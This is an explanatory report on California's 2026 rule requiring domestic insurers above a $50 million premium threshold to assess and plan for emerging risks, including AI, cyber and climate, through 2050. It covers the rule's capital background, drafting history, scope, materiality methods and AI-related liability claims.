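# California's rule requiring insurers to assess AI risks in long-term solvency planning

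## Insurer solvency and the making of California's rule

The Long-Term Solvency Planning Regulation is a California rule on how insurers prepare for risks that may take decades to build up. Ricardo Lara, the elected Insurance Commissioner who leads the California Department of Insurance (the Department), finalized it in autumn 2026, as Insurance Journal reported in *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). The rule requires domestic insurers, meaning those whose legal home is California, to assess how climate change, artificial intelligence, cyber threats and other emerging risks could affect their finances. They must project these effects to 2050 and show their work to the Department's examiners. The rule sets no new capital charge, so an insurer that finds a serious AI risk in its business does not automatically have to hold more money against it.

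The rule nevertheless sits in the part of California law that deals with capital, and the reason lies in how insurers fail.

### How an insurer fails, and what the capital formula catches

Insurers collect premiums and invest them, then pay claims months or years later in amounts that nobody knew when the company set its prices. The largest debt on an insurer's books is therefore an estimate. An insurer's capital is what remains of its assets after subtracting that estimate and its other debts. Solvency is the ability to pay claims and other debts as they fall due, now and later, and capital is the cushion that preserves it when the estimate turns out too low.

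An insurer can lose money through its liabilities or its assets. It may misjudge its underwriting, which is the choice of what risks to insure, on what terms and at what price. The bonds it holds may default, or the shares it owns may fall in value. If it bought reinsurance, which passes part of its losses to another insurer, the other insurer may be unable to pay. Most insurers survive any one of these problems in a bad year. An insurer fails when its losses exceed its capital, and outsiders may not notice until well afterward because its main debt, what it will owe on claims, is an estimate. Regulators therefore want a warning while the insurer still has some capital left.

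For a long time, American states required every insurer to hold the same fixed minimum of capital, whatever its size or the riskiness of its business, according to *Risk-Based Capital*, a page from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The typical minimum in 1990 was two or three million dollars. NAIC (2024) cites a federal count of 176 life and health insurers that became insolvent between 1975 and 1990, four-fifths of them after 1982. The NAIC, through which state regulators write common standards, responded with risk-based capital (RBC), a minimum that grows with the size and riskiness of the business. It adopted the version for property and casualty insurers in December 1993, according to the actuarial paper *Risk-Based Capital Requirements*, and California wrote the system into its own law with effect from January 1997.

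The California Legislature's *California Insurance Code* names the risks that the property and casualty formula must count: assets, credit, underwriting, and a residual class of other business risks. It leaves the arithmetic to the NAIC's instructions and lets the formula adjust for covariance, which is the degree to which the risks move together. Stripped down, the calculation looks like this:

Capital requirement = √(asset charge² + credit charge² + underwriting charge²)

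The formula uses a square root because the risks rarely all strike in the same year. Suppose an insurer has charges of $30 million for its assets, $10 million for credit (largely the chance that reinsurers do not pay) and $60 million for underwriting. Adding them gives $100 million. Squaring each charge, adding the squares and taking the root gives about $68 million, a third less. The full formula works on the same principle but has more terms, including a separate catastrophe charge, and adds some items outside the root.

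Under the NAIC's instructions, the insurer then halves the result to get its authorized control level, the benchmark at which the regulator may take control. In this example, that level is about $34 million. An insurer's RBC ratio is its adjusted capital (roughly, the capital on its regulatory accounts) divided by its authorized control level. If the insurer in the example has $90 million, its ratio is about 265 percent. The Insurance Code sets four thresholds below which action is required.

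| Level | RBC ratio below | In the example, capital below | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company action | 200% | $68 million | The insurer has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital |
| Regulatory action | 150% | $51 million | The commissioner must require a plan, examine the insurer and issue a corrective order |
| Authorized control | 100% | $34 million | The commissioner may also take control of the insurer |
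| Mandatory control | 70% | $24 million | The commissioner must take control, though a delay of up to 90 days is possible if recovery looks likely |

An insurer with a ratio between 200 and 300 percent must also file a plan if a trend test shows deterioration, so the company in the example may still have to file one. At the lowest level, the commissioner may let a property and casualty insurer that has stopped selling policies pay off its remaining claims under supervision.

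The RBC system works as a warning only over a short horizon. Each RBC report describes the calendar year just ended, and even a troubled insurer's recovery plan has to project results for only the current year and the next four. The formula also depends on which charges the NAIC has included. A risk without its own charge counts only to the extent that broader charges capture it, and none of the four risk classes in the Insurance Code is specific to AI.

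Another weakness of the square root is that it gives a discount for risks that strike separately, but some causes trigger several losses at once. A fault in widely used software, for example, could produce claims from an insurer's policyholders and, in the same week, lower the price of the technology shares the insurer owns. If both losses reached the size of their charges, the insurer would lose $90 million, well above the $68 million that the formula counts.

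### The legal basis: a duty without a number

In section 739.2(d) of the Insurance Code, the California Legislature declared it desirable for insurers to hold more capital than the risk-based capital (RBC) formula requires. Insurers "shall seek to maintain capital above the RBC levels" because the extra capital helps protect them against risks "not accounted for or only partially measured by the risk-based capital requirements."

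This duty is unusual in that it binds every insurer under the article but sets no figure for the extra capital. Because the verb is "seek", an insurer can comply by trying, and the provision gives no way to tell whether it has tried. A high RBC ratio shows that a company holds more than the minimum, but not that it chose the amount with wildfire, a cyberattack or faulty AI in mind, or that the margin would still be enough in 2040.

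The Department's legal argument also relies on section 739.9, which lets the commissioner "adopt reasonable rules necessary for the implementation of this article," an article that includes section 739.2(d). The Department reasons that because section 739.2(d) requires insurers to seek extra capital for risks that the formula misses, the commissioner may require them to identify those risks and show what they are doing about them. The California Department of Insurance's *Long-Term Solvency Planning Workshop Text of Regulation* (2025), the first public draft, applies this reasoning in its opening sentence, which has insurers assemble their analysis "as a means of documenting their efforts" under section 739.2(d). The draft places the new section, numbered 2319.7, in an article titled "Additional Capital."

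The same legal footing helps explain why the rule contains no capital charge. The Insurance Code defines RBC by reference to the NAIC's instructions, as the NAIC amends them. A California-only charge for AI exposure would change a formula that the Legislature has tied to a national body, so the commissioner would probably need a new statute to impose one. Requiring documents is a much smaller step, but it is still open to argument. Section 739.9 allows only rules that are "reasonable" and "necessary", and an insurer challenging the regulation would presumably first dispute that it meets those requirements.

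The October 2025 draft asks insurers to describe how their analysis of climate and technology risk "informs future capital needs." Public Citizen's *Response to REG-2025-00025 Documenting Long-term Solvency Planning and Capital Needs Analyses* (2026), a comment letter from the consumer advocacy group and ten other organizations, argues that the analysis may affect how much capital insurers have to hold, which gives them a reason to play down their risks. Neither the October draft nor the Department's June 2026 summary of its revised text contains a mechanism for turning a finding into a capital requirement. But insurers cannot be sure how an examiner will respond to a frank finding, so they could still have the incentive the letter describes.

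### From workshop draft to final rule

The California Department of Insurance released its draft on 28 October 2025, together with its *Invitation to Prenotice Public Discussion on Long-Term Solvency Planning* (2025). In the invitation, the Department said it aimed to clarify what information about emerging risks it would consider in future financial examinations, its periodic confidential inspections of insurers. It also asked for alternatives that could deliver the same benefits. An online workshop followed on 14 November. This stage was informal, so comments did not enter the official record and the Department did not have to answer them. Insurers seem to have resisted the proposal, judging by the headline of Hilton (2025), *California proposes greater 'solvency' oversight of insurers; industry balks*.

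Formal rulemaking began on 12 June 2026, when the Department's notice appeared in the California Office of Administrative Law's *California Regulatory Notice Register* (2026) and the Department released a revised text. The public could comment until 28 July, when the Department also held an online hearing. Flesch (2026) reported within a week of the notice, in *Calif. Insurer Solvency Rule Critical But Limited, Pros Say*, that some industry experts thought the updated proposal still fell short. A letter from the consumer group Public Citizen, dated the day of the hearing, made a similar complaint. Its signatories, including former Insurance Commissioner Dave Jones, supported long-term planning in principle but said the proposal would not make insurers deal with climate risk in any meaningful way.

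The California Department of Insurance announced the outcome in *California sets global standard for insurance resilience*, and Insurance Journal reported it on 2 November 2026. The report gives no date for Lara's adoption of the rule, state approval or legal effect.

A rule that is final in this sense has not yet taken effect. The Office of Administrative Law reviews California agencies' regulations before they take effect, and it generally has up to 30 working days, according to InsureReinsure's *California Intervenor Reforms Move to Final Review* (2026), which covers a different California Department of Insurance rule. If the office approves a regulation, it files the text with the Secretary of State. When Lara's rule on catastrophe models reached that point two years earlier, the Department's *In a California "first," Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation* (2024) described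 the filing as the official conclusion of the process.

It is unclear whether the solvency rule had reached the Secretary of State by the end of November 2026. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Regulations Effective January 1, 2027* lists rules filed there between 1 September and 30 November that take effect on that date, and Section 2319.7 is not among them. Approval was probably still pending, but the omission does not prove this because the office lists rules with other effective dates elsewhere. If the Department submitted its file at the start of November, the office's 30 working days for review would end in about mid-December. Under the state's quarterly calendar, a rule filed with the Secretary of State in December would ordinarily take effect on 1 April 2027.

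A delay of a few months would matter little to insurers, because the June notice gives them until 1 January 2028 to assemble the material. Politics may matter more, because Lara is leaving office and his elected successor, Jane Kim, intends to review his insurance reforms (Jergler, 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*).

### What changed between the versions

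The October draft required insurers to "maintain and keep current" their material but set no date for them to start. The 2028 date is the most obvious addition in the June notice, which the California Office of Administrative Law published. The notice also requires insurers that grow past the rule's $50 million premium threshold after 2026 to meet the fuller requirements once they do.

A second change concerns stress tests, which calculate how a severe but plausible event would affect an insurer's capital. In October the Department asked for them only on climate scenarios. By June it had added scenarios for transition risk, the financial risk from the economy's move away from technologies that emit greenhouse gases. A property insurer with modest exposure to floods might still hold many oil company bonds, which the October wording could have left untested. Neither version extends the stress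 tests to AI or cyber events, for which the insurer must provide projections and a response.

The Department also seems to have widened the required analysis. The October draft told insurers to analyze whatever risks they judged material, but its detailed list of required contents covered only technology and climate. Insurers had to consider transition risks, and other risks likely to grow more volatile over twenty years, when deciding which risks were material, but the list had no separate entries for them. The June notice describes a plan that responds to all the risks the insurer has identified, with projections and mitigation strategies for 2030, 2040 and 2050.

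One revision, however, loosened the requirements for AI. The October draft tied an insurer's long-term investment targets to its technology risks and its physical climate risks, such as wildfire and flood. The June notice ties them to physical and transition risks and no longer names technology risk. Under the June wording, then, an insurer worried about how much of its portfolio depends on AI companies must analyze that exposure and plan for it, but need not set a target and measure progress toward it.

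The way the rule covers AI did not change. Neither the October draft nor the Department's June notice contains the words "artificial intelligence." Both refer to "emerging issues related to technology and innovation," which the draft specifies as the growth of large datasets and data processing, data quality and security, and cyber security. The Department's press releases do mention AI by name. The phrase is a weak textual basis for covering AI, but its breadth is useful in a rule meant to last until 2050, since examiners in 2040 may worry about technologies that don't have names yet.

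The Department could have amended the text again after the July hearing, as long as it gave the public at least 15 days to see the changes. Insurance Journal's account of the final rule repeats the $50 million threshold and the coverage of underwriting, investments and operations, and lists AI and cyber threats among the risks. It does not mention the 2028 deadline, the stress tests or the investment targets, so this report takes those details from the June notice.

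### The Department's reasons

Insurers price risk from past losses. In a June notice in the California Office of Administrative Law's register, the Department argues that for emerging risks they "cannot rely on historical data alone" and need models of the future and plans based on them. The Department expects fewer undercapitalized or insolvent insurers, fewer sudden withdrawals from the market, smaller price shocks for customers, and better data for spotting problems that many insurers share. It does not quantify any of these benefits. It is plausible that long-range planning prevents insolvencies, but the Department cites no case in the notice where such planning saved an insurer.

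Some of the notice's aims have little to do with solvency in the narrow sense. It is meant to align insurers' planning with California's goal of carbon neutrality by 2045, draw their attention to growing markets such as electric vehicles, and encourage investment in green energy. These aims help explain why the climate provisions are much more detailed than the technological ones.

Lara's reason concerning technology was more practical. When the first draft came out, he said that technological advances "are advancing faster than our departmental resources" (Cueto, 2025, *California proposes long-term solvency regulation*). A regulator that cannot keep up with how insurers use AI, or with the AI risks they cover, has reason to make insurers do the initial analysis, but it then depends on the judgment of the companies it supervises.

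Lara also presented the rule as drawing on other countries' experience. In *Resilience is a global responsibility* (2026), the California Department of Insurance press release that accompanied the June notice, he said that California's "go-it-alone approach" had not served consumers well. The release describes the regulation as the first of its kind in any American state. It credits the experience of financial authorities in France, Britain, the Netherlands, Canada and Singapore, which have tested how insurers would perform in projected future scenarios. The main technical source is the climate risk framework of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, the global body for insurance regulators, to which Lara had contributed over three years.

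Lara mentioned both AI and climate change when he spoke of lessons learned with foreign colleagues. But the framework that the Department cites is about climate, as is the association's 2025 paper on supervision, which Insurance Journal links to in its report on the final rule. An insurer assessing wildfire risk or stranded oil assets can therefore use guidance that supervisors in many countries helped write. The Department has pointed to no comparable guidance for AI, so insurers will have to develop much of the method themselves.

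## Which insurers must comply, with what and by when

California's rule applies only to insurers legally based (domiciled) in the state, regardless of how many Californians an insurer covers. Those that wrote $50 million or less of direct premium across the United States in the relevant year only have to keep a file on the technology their customers use to reduce losses. Those that wrote more must also assess and plan for emerging risks, including those from AI.

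### Domicile

The October 2025 draft, the California Department of Insurance's *Long-Term Solvency Planning* (2025), applies only to "domestic insurers". The Department's June 2026 notice, published in the California Office of Administrative Law's register, likewise uses "insurer" to mean one domiciled in California. An insurer's domicile is the state whose law governs it as a company, which may not be where it has its offices or most of its customers. The limit to California-domiciled insurers follows from the statute behind the rule, which requires yearly capital reports from them. It also fits American practice, in which an insurer's home state does most of the solvency supervision and other states largely rely on the result.

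Public statements have made the rule look broader than this. Insurance Journal began its report on the final version with the words "California insurers", which many readers would take to mean any company that sells policies in the state. The California Department of Insurance's invitation to the 2025 workshop said that "insurance companies operating in California" share the responsibility to prepare. The department's June 2026 press release correctly refers to "California-based" companies, but also mentions $8.2 trillion of insurers' assets, which seems to be a figure for the whole industry.

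Two large home insurers in California, State Farm General and Allstate Insurance Company, have long been domiciled in Illinois, so neither has to prepare anything under the rule unless it moves its legal home to California. State Farm General is the state's largest home insurer and does nearly all its business there. The Department hopes that long-term planning will make sudden withdrawals from the market rarer, but insurers like these could stop selling new policies in California without ever having shown the Department a plan for 2040.

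An insurance group usually consists of several companies, each with its own domicile. The October draft applies its tests to each insurer and has no provision for adding affiliates together. A national group could therefore own one California company that must comply, while sister companies with far more California customers need not. A group could also own three California companies that each write $40 million, and none would be above the threshold even though they write $120 million in total.

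In its June notice, the Department counts 106 affected insurers and divides its estimate of the total cost of compliance by that number to get an average. It does not say how many of them write more than $50 million. It describes the businesses directly affected as "relatively large", which is weak evidence that a good share of them are above the threshold. The count therefore establishes only that at most 106 companies would have to assess their AI risks, and the actual number is probably lower.

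### The $50 million threshold

The premium test counts an insurer's premium from every state and every line of insurance, but not from other countries. A company domiciled in California that writes $10 million there and $45 million in Nevada and Arizona is over the threshold.

Direct premium is what policyholders pay before the insurer passes any of it on to reinsurers. An insurer that writes $60 million and pays $50 million to reinsurers therefore counts as a $60 million company, although it keeps only a small part of the risk. Measuring size this way is defensible because the insurer still owes policyholders the full amount if its reinsurers fail to pay.

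A company that only reinsures others sells no policies to the public and so has no direct premium. Under the October wording, this measure would apparently give a California reinsurer with billions of dollars in liabilities the same duties as a very small insurer, even though a single AI failure that hit many of its client insurers at once could cost it a great deal.

The threshold is also a fixed dollar amount, not adjusted for inflation in the October draft, so rising prices alone will push insurers across it. Public Citizen cites estimates that American property insurance prices rose 24 percent between 2021 and 2024 and a further 12 percent in 2025. The combined increase of about 39 percent would raise an insurer's premiums from $37 million to about $51 million with no new customers. Over the decades the rule is meant to cover, the number of insurers with the fuller duties will probably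 grow even if California's insurers themselves do not.

### The portfolio that every domestic insurer keeps

All domestic insurers, whatever their size, must keep a portfolio on the risk mitigation technologies that their policyholders use. Neither the October draft nor the June notice defines these technologies. A home insurer could include ember-resistant vents, which help keep burning fragments out of an attic during a wildfire, and sensors that shut off the water when a pipe leaks. An insurer that sells cyber cover could include its customers' backup systems and login protections. The Department's publicity concentrates on wildfire, flood and heat, but the duty as worded is not limited to climate risks.

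Under the October draft, an insurer had to file only "any data in its possession" and any analysis it had already done of how well the technologies work. It did not have to survey its customers or commission a study, so a company that never asked about leak sensors would have nothing to file about them. In the June notice, the Department describes a portfolio of the technologies and leaves out the phrase "in its possession". Insurers may now have to find out what their customers use, but the notice is a summary and the duty may well be the same.

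Many home insurers will already have some of this material. As Public Citizen points out, California requires them to give discounts for measures that protect individual properties from wildfire. To apply a discount, an insurer has to know which homes have these protections, and can therefore compare their claims with those from other homes.

Comparing homes with and without leak sensors can overstate how much the sensors reduce claims. Suppose that 10,000 insured homes with sensors have 100 water claims in a year, while 20,000 homes without them have 300. The claim rates are 1 percent and 1.5 percent, so the rate is a third lower in homes with sensors. But people who buy sensors may also look after their plumbing better or live in newer houses, in which case the sensors explain only part of the difference. An insurer that expects a third fewer claims after giving sensors to everyone could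 set its prices too low. The Department hopes to learn from these portfolios how effective different technologies are, and it will have to allow for the same problem when it compares insurers.

The portfolio has little to do with an insurer's own exposure to AI. A small insurer could compile an excellent one without considering what would happen if an AI system gave many of its customers the same bad advice.

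### What larger insurers add

A domestic insurer above the threshold must also prepare a materiality assessment, its documented judgment of which emerging risks and opportunities could affect its underwriting, investments or operations. It must then analyze the risks it judged material and plan its response. The projections, stress tests and investment targets are part of these duties.

An insurer must describe how it will approach new insurance products for emerging technologies. The October draft lists products for low-emission buildings and vehicles, natural infrastructure and risks peculiar to California's ecosystems, but the list is not exhaustive, and a policy covering losses from faulty AI would fit the general description. The insurer must also explain how it will build expertise in climate and technology risk. Under the October wording, if it buys this expertise, it must name every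 outside firm it uses. Examiners could then notice if many insurers were relying on the same few advisers, whose mistakes would affect all of them.

Insurance Journal's account of the final rule describes the evaluation of operations, investments and underwriting as a requirement for insurers in general, and mentions "enhanced requirements" for those with more than $50 million of premium. In the October draft and the June notice, that evaluation is itself one of the enhanced requirements. The Department could have extended it to small insurers after the July hearing, but it seems more likely that a short news report merged the two sets of duties. A California insurer below the threshold should check the final text before concluding that it can leave AI out.

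### The 2028 deadline and the years after it

The June notice requires insurers to have the documents ready by 1 January 2028. They do not have to send anything to the Department on that day, but they must make the material available at their next financial examination, which could be years later for some companies.

The notice treats 2026 as the first year for the premium test. An insurer will know its 2026 total when it closes its accounts early in 2027, and will then have most of a year to prepare. The incoming commissioner, Jane Kim, will be in office by then, but an insurer that waits for the outcome of her review of Lara's reforms risks missing the deadline. Once the rule is in force, changing the date generally requires another rulemaking, and the deadline stands in the meantime.

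Insurers must keep both the portfolio and the materiality assessment current beyond 2028, although neither version of the rule available before the July hearing specifies how often to revise them. A yearly update might be enough for wildfire exposure, but an assessment of AI risk can go out of date much faster, for example when an insurer hands claims decisions to a new system or its customers start using AI agents that can spend money. An insurer that finished its assessment in December 2027 and did not update it before an examination in 2031 would have met the deadline but not the duty to keep the assessment current.

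The Department's June notice gives no separate deadline for insurers that grow past the threshold after 2026 and so take on the fuller duties. An insurer that crosses it in 2027 will not have its final premium total for that year until after 1 January 2028, so it cannot be certain by the deadline that the fuller duties apply. It makes sense for an insurer that expects to end 2027 near $50 million to start early.

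Under the October draft, the fuller duties depended only on the previous calendar year, so an insurer that fell back below $50 million would no longer have had them the following year. In the June notice, the Department explains what happens when an insurer rises above the threshold, but not what happens when one falls below it.

### Three insurers

For example, a California insurer that writes $30 million a year of liability cover for small software firms must, by 1 January 2028, assemble what it knows about the security tools its customers use and any analysis it has done of whether those tools reduce claims. It does not have to assess its exposure to AI, even if most of its customers build their products on the same AI model and a fault in that model could bring claims from all of them. It still has the general duty to seek capital above the RBC minimum, but the rule does not require it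 to document that effort beyond the portfolio. If its premium grows by 5 percent a year from 2026, it will pass $50 million in 2037, seven years after the first projection date (2030) and three years before the second.

A California insurer with $400 million of premium is well above the threshold, even if only a tenth of that premium comes from California customers and reinsurers take most of the risk. It needs the portfolio, the materiality assessment and the full plan by the same date. If it sells home and business insurance, uses AI to sort claims and holds a large amount of technology company debt, all three activities belong in the assessment. The claims system could cause losses even if none of the insurer's policies covered AI. If the insurer later sold its business insurance line and its premium fell to $45 million, the October wording would require only the portfolio the following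 year.

The third company is domiciled in another state and sells $2 billion of insurance a year in California. It has no duties under the rule, not even to keep the portfolio, although it may hold better data on California's fire-resistant homes than any domestic insurer. If it owns a California subsidiary that writes $70 million, the subsidiary must comply in full. The subsidiary's assessment would cover only its own underwriting, investments and operations, so the Department could receive a detailed analysis of the subsidiary but nothing under this rule about the parent's California business.

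## Deciding which risks are material

An insurer above the $50 million threshold must first decide which emerging risks are material. The California Department of Insurance's October 2025 draft requires it to analyze and plan for "those risks the insurer determines to be material risks." If it decides an AI risk is not material, it does not have to give examiners a projection of that risk or a strategy for dealing with it.

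The draft requires an insurer to document risks and opportunities that "could reasonably be expected to affect" its underwriting, investments or operations, but sets no minimum size for the effect. Read literally, this test would cover almost anything. The June 2026 notice in the California Office of Administrative Law's register instead describes risks that are "material to their business," but doesn't define material. Under either wording, the insurer has to set its own cutoff.

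### The four categories

The materiality assessment must address four categories of risk, whatever the insurer concludes about each. One is technology and innovation, where AI mainly belongs.

The October draft also includes physical climate risk, which covers sudden events, such as extreme weather, and slow changes that become pronounced in ten to twenty-five years, such as sea-level rise, water shortages and falling farm yields. An insurer of orchards might therefore have to consider a falling water table even if it produces no claims this year.

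A third category, transition risk, includes the effects of future government action. The June notice attributes this risk to "reduced reliance on lower–greenhouse–gas emitting technologies," which is presumably a mistake because it reverses the meaning.

The last category covers any other risk whose volatility is likely to increase over twenty years. The October draft gives changes in technology, economic trends and litigation as examples. Volatility is an awkward test because a risk can grow without becoming more erratic. If an insurer's AI-related claims rose by exactly $2 million every year, the increases would be predictable, but after ten years the insurer would be paying $20 million a year more than at the start. A cautious insurer would include a risk like that anyway. The October wording seems to limit this category to risks that "could disrupt access to capital," a condition that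 the June notice leaves out.

The rule also covers opportunities, though unevenly. The October draft mentions them under technology and transition, and the June notice adds them to the last category. For AI, they might include faster claims handling, better fraud detection or a new policy that covers losses from faulty AI. However, the October draft requires projections only for material risks, and it mentions opportunities again mainly where the insurer describes its approach to new products.

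An insurer should assess the savings from AI separately from the potential losses. Suppose AI saves it $3 million a year in claims handling and exposes it to a possible $25 million loss. Over ten years the savings exceed the loss, but if the loss comes in the second year, the insurer has to absorb most of it from capital.

### Whether the rule covers AI

Neither the October draft nor the June notice contains the words "artificial intelligence," so an insurer has to rely on broader wording to identify which AI risks are covered. Some fit easily into the draft's examples of technology risk. A pricing model trained on faulty records is a data quality problem, and a criminal who tricks an AI assistant into revealing customer files has breached the insurer's cyber security.

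Other AI risks match none of the examples. A policyholder's AI agent might give a customer bad advice and leave the insurer with a liability claim, or the insurer might own bonds from an AI company that later defaults. These risks probably come under the general phrase "emerging issues related to technology and innovation," because the draft introduces its examples with "including," which normally means the list is incomplete. If they don't, they could come under the category for other volatile risks, whose examples include technological change and litigation.

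The transition category covers "the emergence and expansion of new technologies," but only as part of the move away from greenhouse gases, so a faulty chatbot would not belong there.

The California Department of Insurance has been more direct in its publicity. The subheading of its June press release lists "misuse of artificial intelligence" among the threats that the rule addresses, and the release later groups AI with data quality and large datasets under cybersecurity. This is narrower than the draft in one respect, because an AI system can also lose an insurer a lot of money by being wrong, without any misuse or attack. The press release does not bind insurers, but it is good evidence of what the Department wants its examiners to look for.

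Insurance Journal's report on the final rule also mentions AI, but it paraphrases the rule, so it does not show whether the Department added the reference to AI to the final text or only to its publicity.

Whether the final text mentions AI makes little practical difference for most insurers. A company that uses AI, or insures businesses that do, cannot sensibly address technology without discussing AI, though it may still conclude that its AI risks are not material. If the final text omits the term, a company that never mentioned AI would have a technical defense, but the Department examining it has said publicly that the rule covers AI.

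California has also shown interest in insurers' use of AI outside this rule by joining a pilot of an NAIC tool for evaluating their AI systems, planned for March to September 2026, according to Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. The results are meant to inform how regulators review insurers' financial risks as well as their treatment of customers.

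### A procedure, with two AI risks

The October draft prescribes no method for deciding what is material. An insurer could proceed as follows:

1. List every way AI could cost the company money through its underwriting, investments or operations, and note which AI model or supplier each one depends on.
2. Estimate the loss in a severe but plausible case, and roughly how likely that case is in a year.
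3. Compare the loss with a threshold chosen in advance and tied to capital.
4. For each risk left out, write down the reason and what would change the decision.

Suppose the California insurer with $400 million of premium that sells home and business insurance has $300 million of adjusted capital and an authorized control level of $100 million, so its RBC ratio is 300 percent. If its capital fell to $200 million, it would reach the company action level and have to submit a plan to restore its capital, so its margin is $100 million. The insurer decides that a risk is material if it could use up a tenth of that margin, or $10 million.

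The choice of one tenth is a matter of judgment, but insurers have good reason to measure against spare capital rather than total capital. Another insurer might also have $300 million in capital but an authorized control level of $140 million. It would reach the company action level at $280 million, so a $10 million loss would use up half its $20 million margin.

Now suppose that 1,500 of the first insurer's business customers use the same AI agent to advise their own clients. Their liability policies neither mention nor exclude AI. After a faulty update, one in ten of these customers faces a claim, and each claim costs $300,000, including legal fees. The claims total $45 million. Reinsurers pay everything above $25 million, so the insurer loses $25 million. Its RBC ratio falls to 275 percent, which is well past the threshold, so this risk is material.

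The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the insurer should show how much the result depends on it. At $300,000 each, 34 claims exceed $10 million, so the risk is material if the fault leads to claims against just over 2 percent of the customers who use the agent. An examiner can question the 2 percent figure more usefully than a single estimate of the total loss.

It is better to use likelihood to exclude far-fetched events than to discount the losses from plausible ones. If the insurer puts the chance of such a fault at 2 percent a year, the average annual cost is only $500,000, but the insurer's capital has to cover the whole $25 million in the year the fault occurs. At a constant 2 percent a year, the probability of at least one such fault from 2028 through 2050 would be about 37 percent.

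The same insurer also uses an AI tool that estimates repair costs from photographs of water damage. It handles 6,000 claims a year, averaging $12,000 each. Suppose an error makes the insurer overpay by 8 percent, and nobody notices until an audit six months later. The loss is about $2.9 million. Underpayment is less of a concern because an adjuster checks every estimate below the contractor's quote. This risk falls below the threshold, so the insurer can leave it out.

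The insurer's note on leaving out this risk should give the $2.9 million estimate and the assumptions behind it, especially the six-month audits and the adjuster's check. It should also say when to reassess the risk, for example if the tool starts handling fire claims or the audits become less frequent. Growth alone could reverse the decision. If the possible loss grew by 15 percent a year from 2028 and the threshold stayed the same, the loss would pass $10 million in 2037.

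An insurer can also make a material risk look immaterial by splitting it into smaller ones. If the same AI model estimates repairs, sets prices, screens for fraud and answers customers, and a fault in each use could cost $3 million, none of the four risks is material separately. Together they could cost $12 million, and a bad update might affect all four uses at once. An insurer should therefore group AI risks by the model or supplier they share.

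### The dispute over insurers' discretion

Public Citizen and ten other groups object to leaving so much of the decision about materiality to insurers. In their July 2026 letter, they argue that companies that judge materiality item by item produce incomplete reports that regulators cannot compare. They add that insurers already have a reason to play down their risks, so those that report accurately could be at a competitive disadvantage.

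As evidence, they say that companies underreported climate risks under the voluntary recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures and under 2010 guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An earlier letter, Public Citizen's *California Department of Insurance Long-Term Solvency Planning Proposal Response* (2025), explains that the SEC guidance required companies to report only the climate risks they themselves considered material, and that many wrote vague boilerplate or did not address climate at all.

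The comparison is fair but imperfect. Those companies were publishing statements for investors, while California's insurers will explain their reasoning confidentially to examiners who can ask for more. Confidentiality also weakens the point about competition, since rivals and customers will not see a frank assessment. An honest insurer would be at a disadvantage mainly if examiners pressed it harder than its less candid competitors. That could well happen, because examiners can more easily question a risk that an insurer has described than notice one it has left out.

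The groups would prefer specific, mandatory reporting requirements for physical and transition risks. "At the very least," they say, insurers should report on every category the Department lists and explain any claim that they face no material risk in one of them. Only this minimum proposal would cover AI. The 2025 letter asked for mandatory analysis of the two climate categories alone, so the later proposal is more useful for AI, although neither letter mentions AI.

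The October draft already provides that the materiality assessment "shall address" all four categories, so an insurer could not skip technology altogether. But it might satisfy that wording with a sentence saying that it had considered technology and found nothing material. The groups' remedy would require it to give reasons.

The July letter also recommends a materiality standard from a body such as the International Sustainability Standards Board. Under that board's standard, information is material if leaving it out could influence investors' decisions. The standard would give insurers a common definition, but it sets no dollar threshold and was written for investors, not policyholders.

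The Department defends discretion on the grounds that insurers need "individualized plans" with enough detail for financial surveillance, according to its June notice, published by the California Office of Administrative Law. Insurers do differ a great deal. The groups say that wildfire is undoubtedly material for every property and casualty insurer covered by the rule, but a company that sells only malpractice cover to doctors may have little exposure to it outside its investments. AI exposure probably varies even more, and insurers have no standard way to measure it, so a mandatory form could produce figures that look comparable but rest on different assumptions.

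However, the Department also expects the rule to improve "comparability," and insurers' discretion over what is material makes their reports harder to compare. Suppose three insurers have the same capital and each could lose $25 million from the same AI fault. The first sets its threshold at $10 million and reports the risk. The second sets its threshold at $50 million and leaves the risk out. The third multiplies the loss by its 2 percent likelihood, gets $500,000, and also leaves it out. The Department would learn of only one of the three exposures and might mistake the most careful insurer for the riskiest.

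Requiring insurers to explain omissions would fix much of this. The two insurers that didn't report AI risk would have to state their reasons, and an examiner could see that one had used a high threshold and the other an average cost. Each explanation might take a page and would not require an industry-wide measure of AI risk. The groups' stronger demand for standardized reporting makes more sense for wildfire than for AI, because insurers already have established catastrophe models for wildfire.

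The Department had the 2025 letter before it revised the text. It extended the investment targets to transition risks, as requested in the letter, but its June notice still describes an assessment of risks material to each insurer's own business. It seems to have kept insurers' discretion deliberately. The July letter arrived on the last day of the formal comment period, so the groups are entitled to a response. That response should appear in the final statement of reasons, which the Department promised to make available on request. Insurance Journal's account of the final rule mentions no requirement to explain omissions.

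An insurer preparing for 2028 would benefit from writing the explanations even if the final text doesn't require them, because its next examination may be years away, and by then the people who decided to leave out an AI risk may no longer work there.

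## AI and cyber claims under the policies insurers sell

An AI failure usually reaches an insurer as an ordinary claim. Someone sues a policyholder over bad advice, a defective product or a road accident, and AI's role may emerge only when lawyers investigate. An insurer therefore cannot find its exposure by searching its policies for the words "artificial intelligence". *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a guide for corporate buyers from the commercial insurer Chubb, treats AI as a multiplier of familiar losses rather than a separate kind of claim.

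### From an AI failure to a claim

Liability policies all respond to AI errors in much the same way. The AI makes a mistake that harms someone, and that person holds the policyholder responsible. If the policy covers this kind of harm and no exclusion applies, the insurer pays for the legal defense and any settlement or judgment, less the policyholder's own share and usually up to a limit. The insurer then bills its reinsurers for the part they agreed to cover.

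Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) cover, pays when a customer loses money through a firm's bad advice or faulty service. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled, holding the airline responsible for information on its own website (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). The award was about C$800, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, and 10,000 such awards would total about C$8 million. An insurer facing those claims might dispute whether answering questions about fares was a "professional service" under its policy.

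Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it. Suppose a lender's AI turns down applicants because of their race. A regulator investigates, the share price falls, and shareholders sue the directors for exaggerating how well the system worked or for failing to supervise it.

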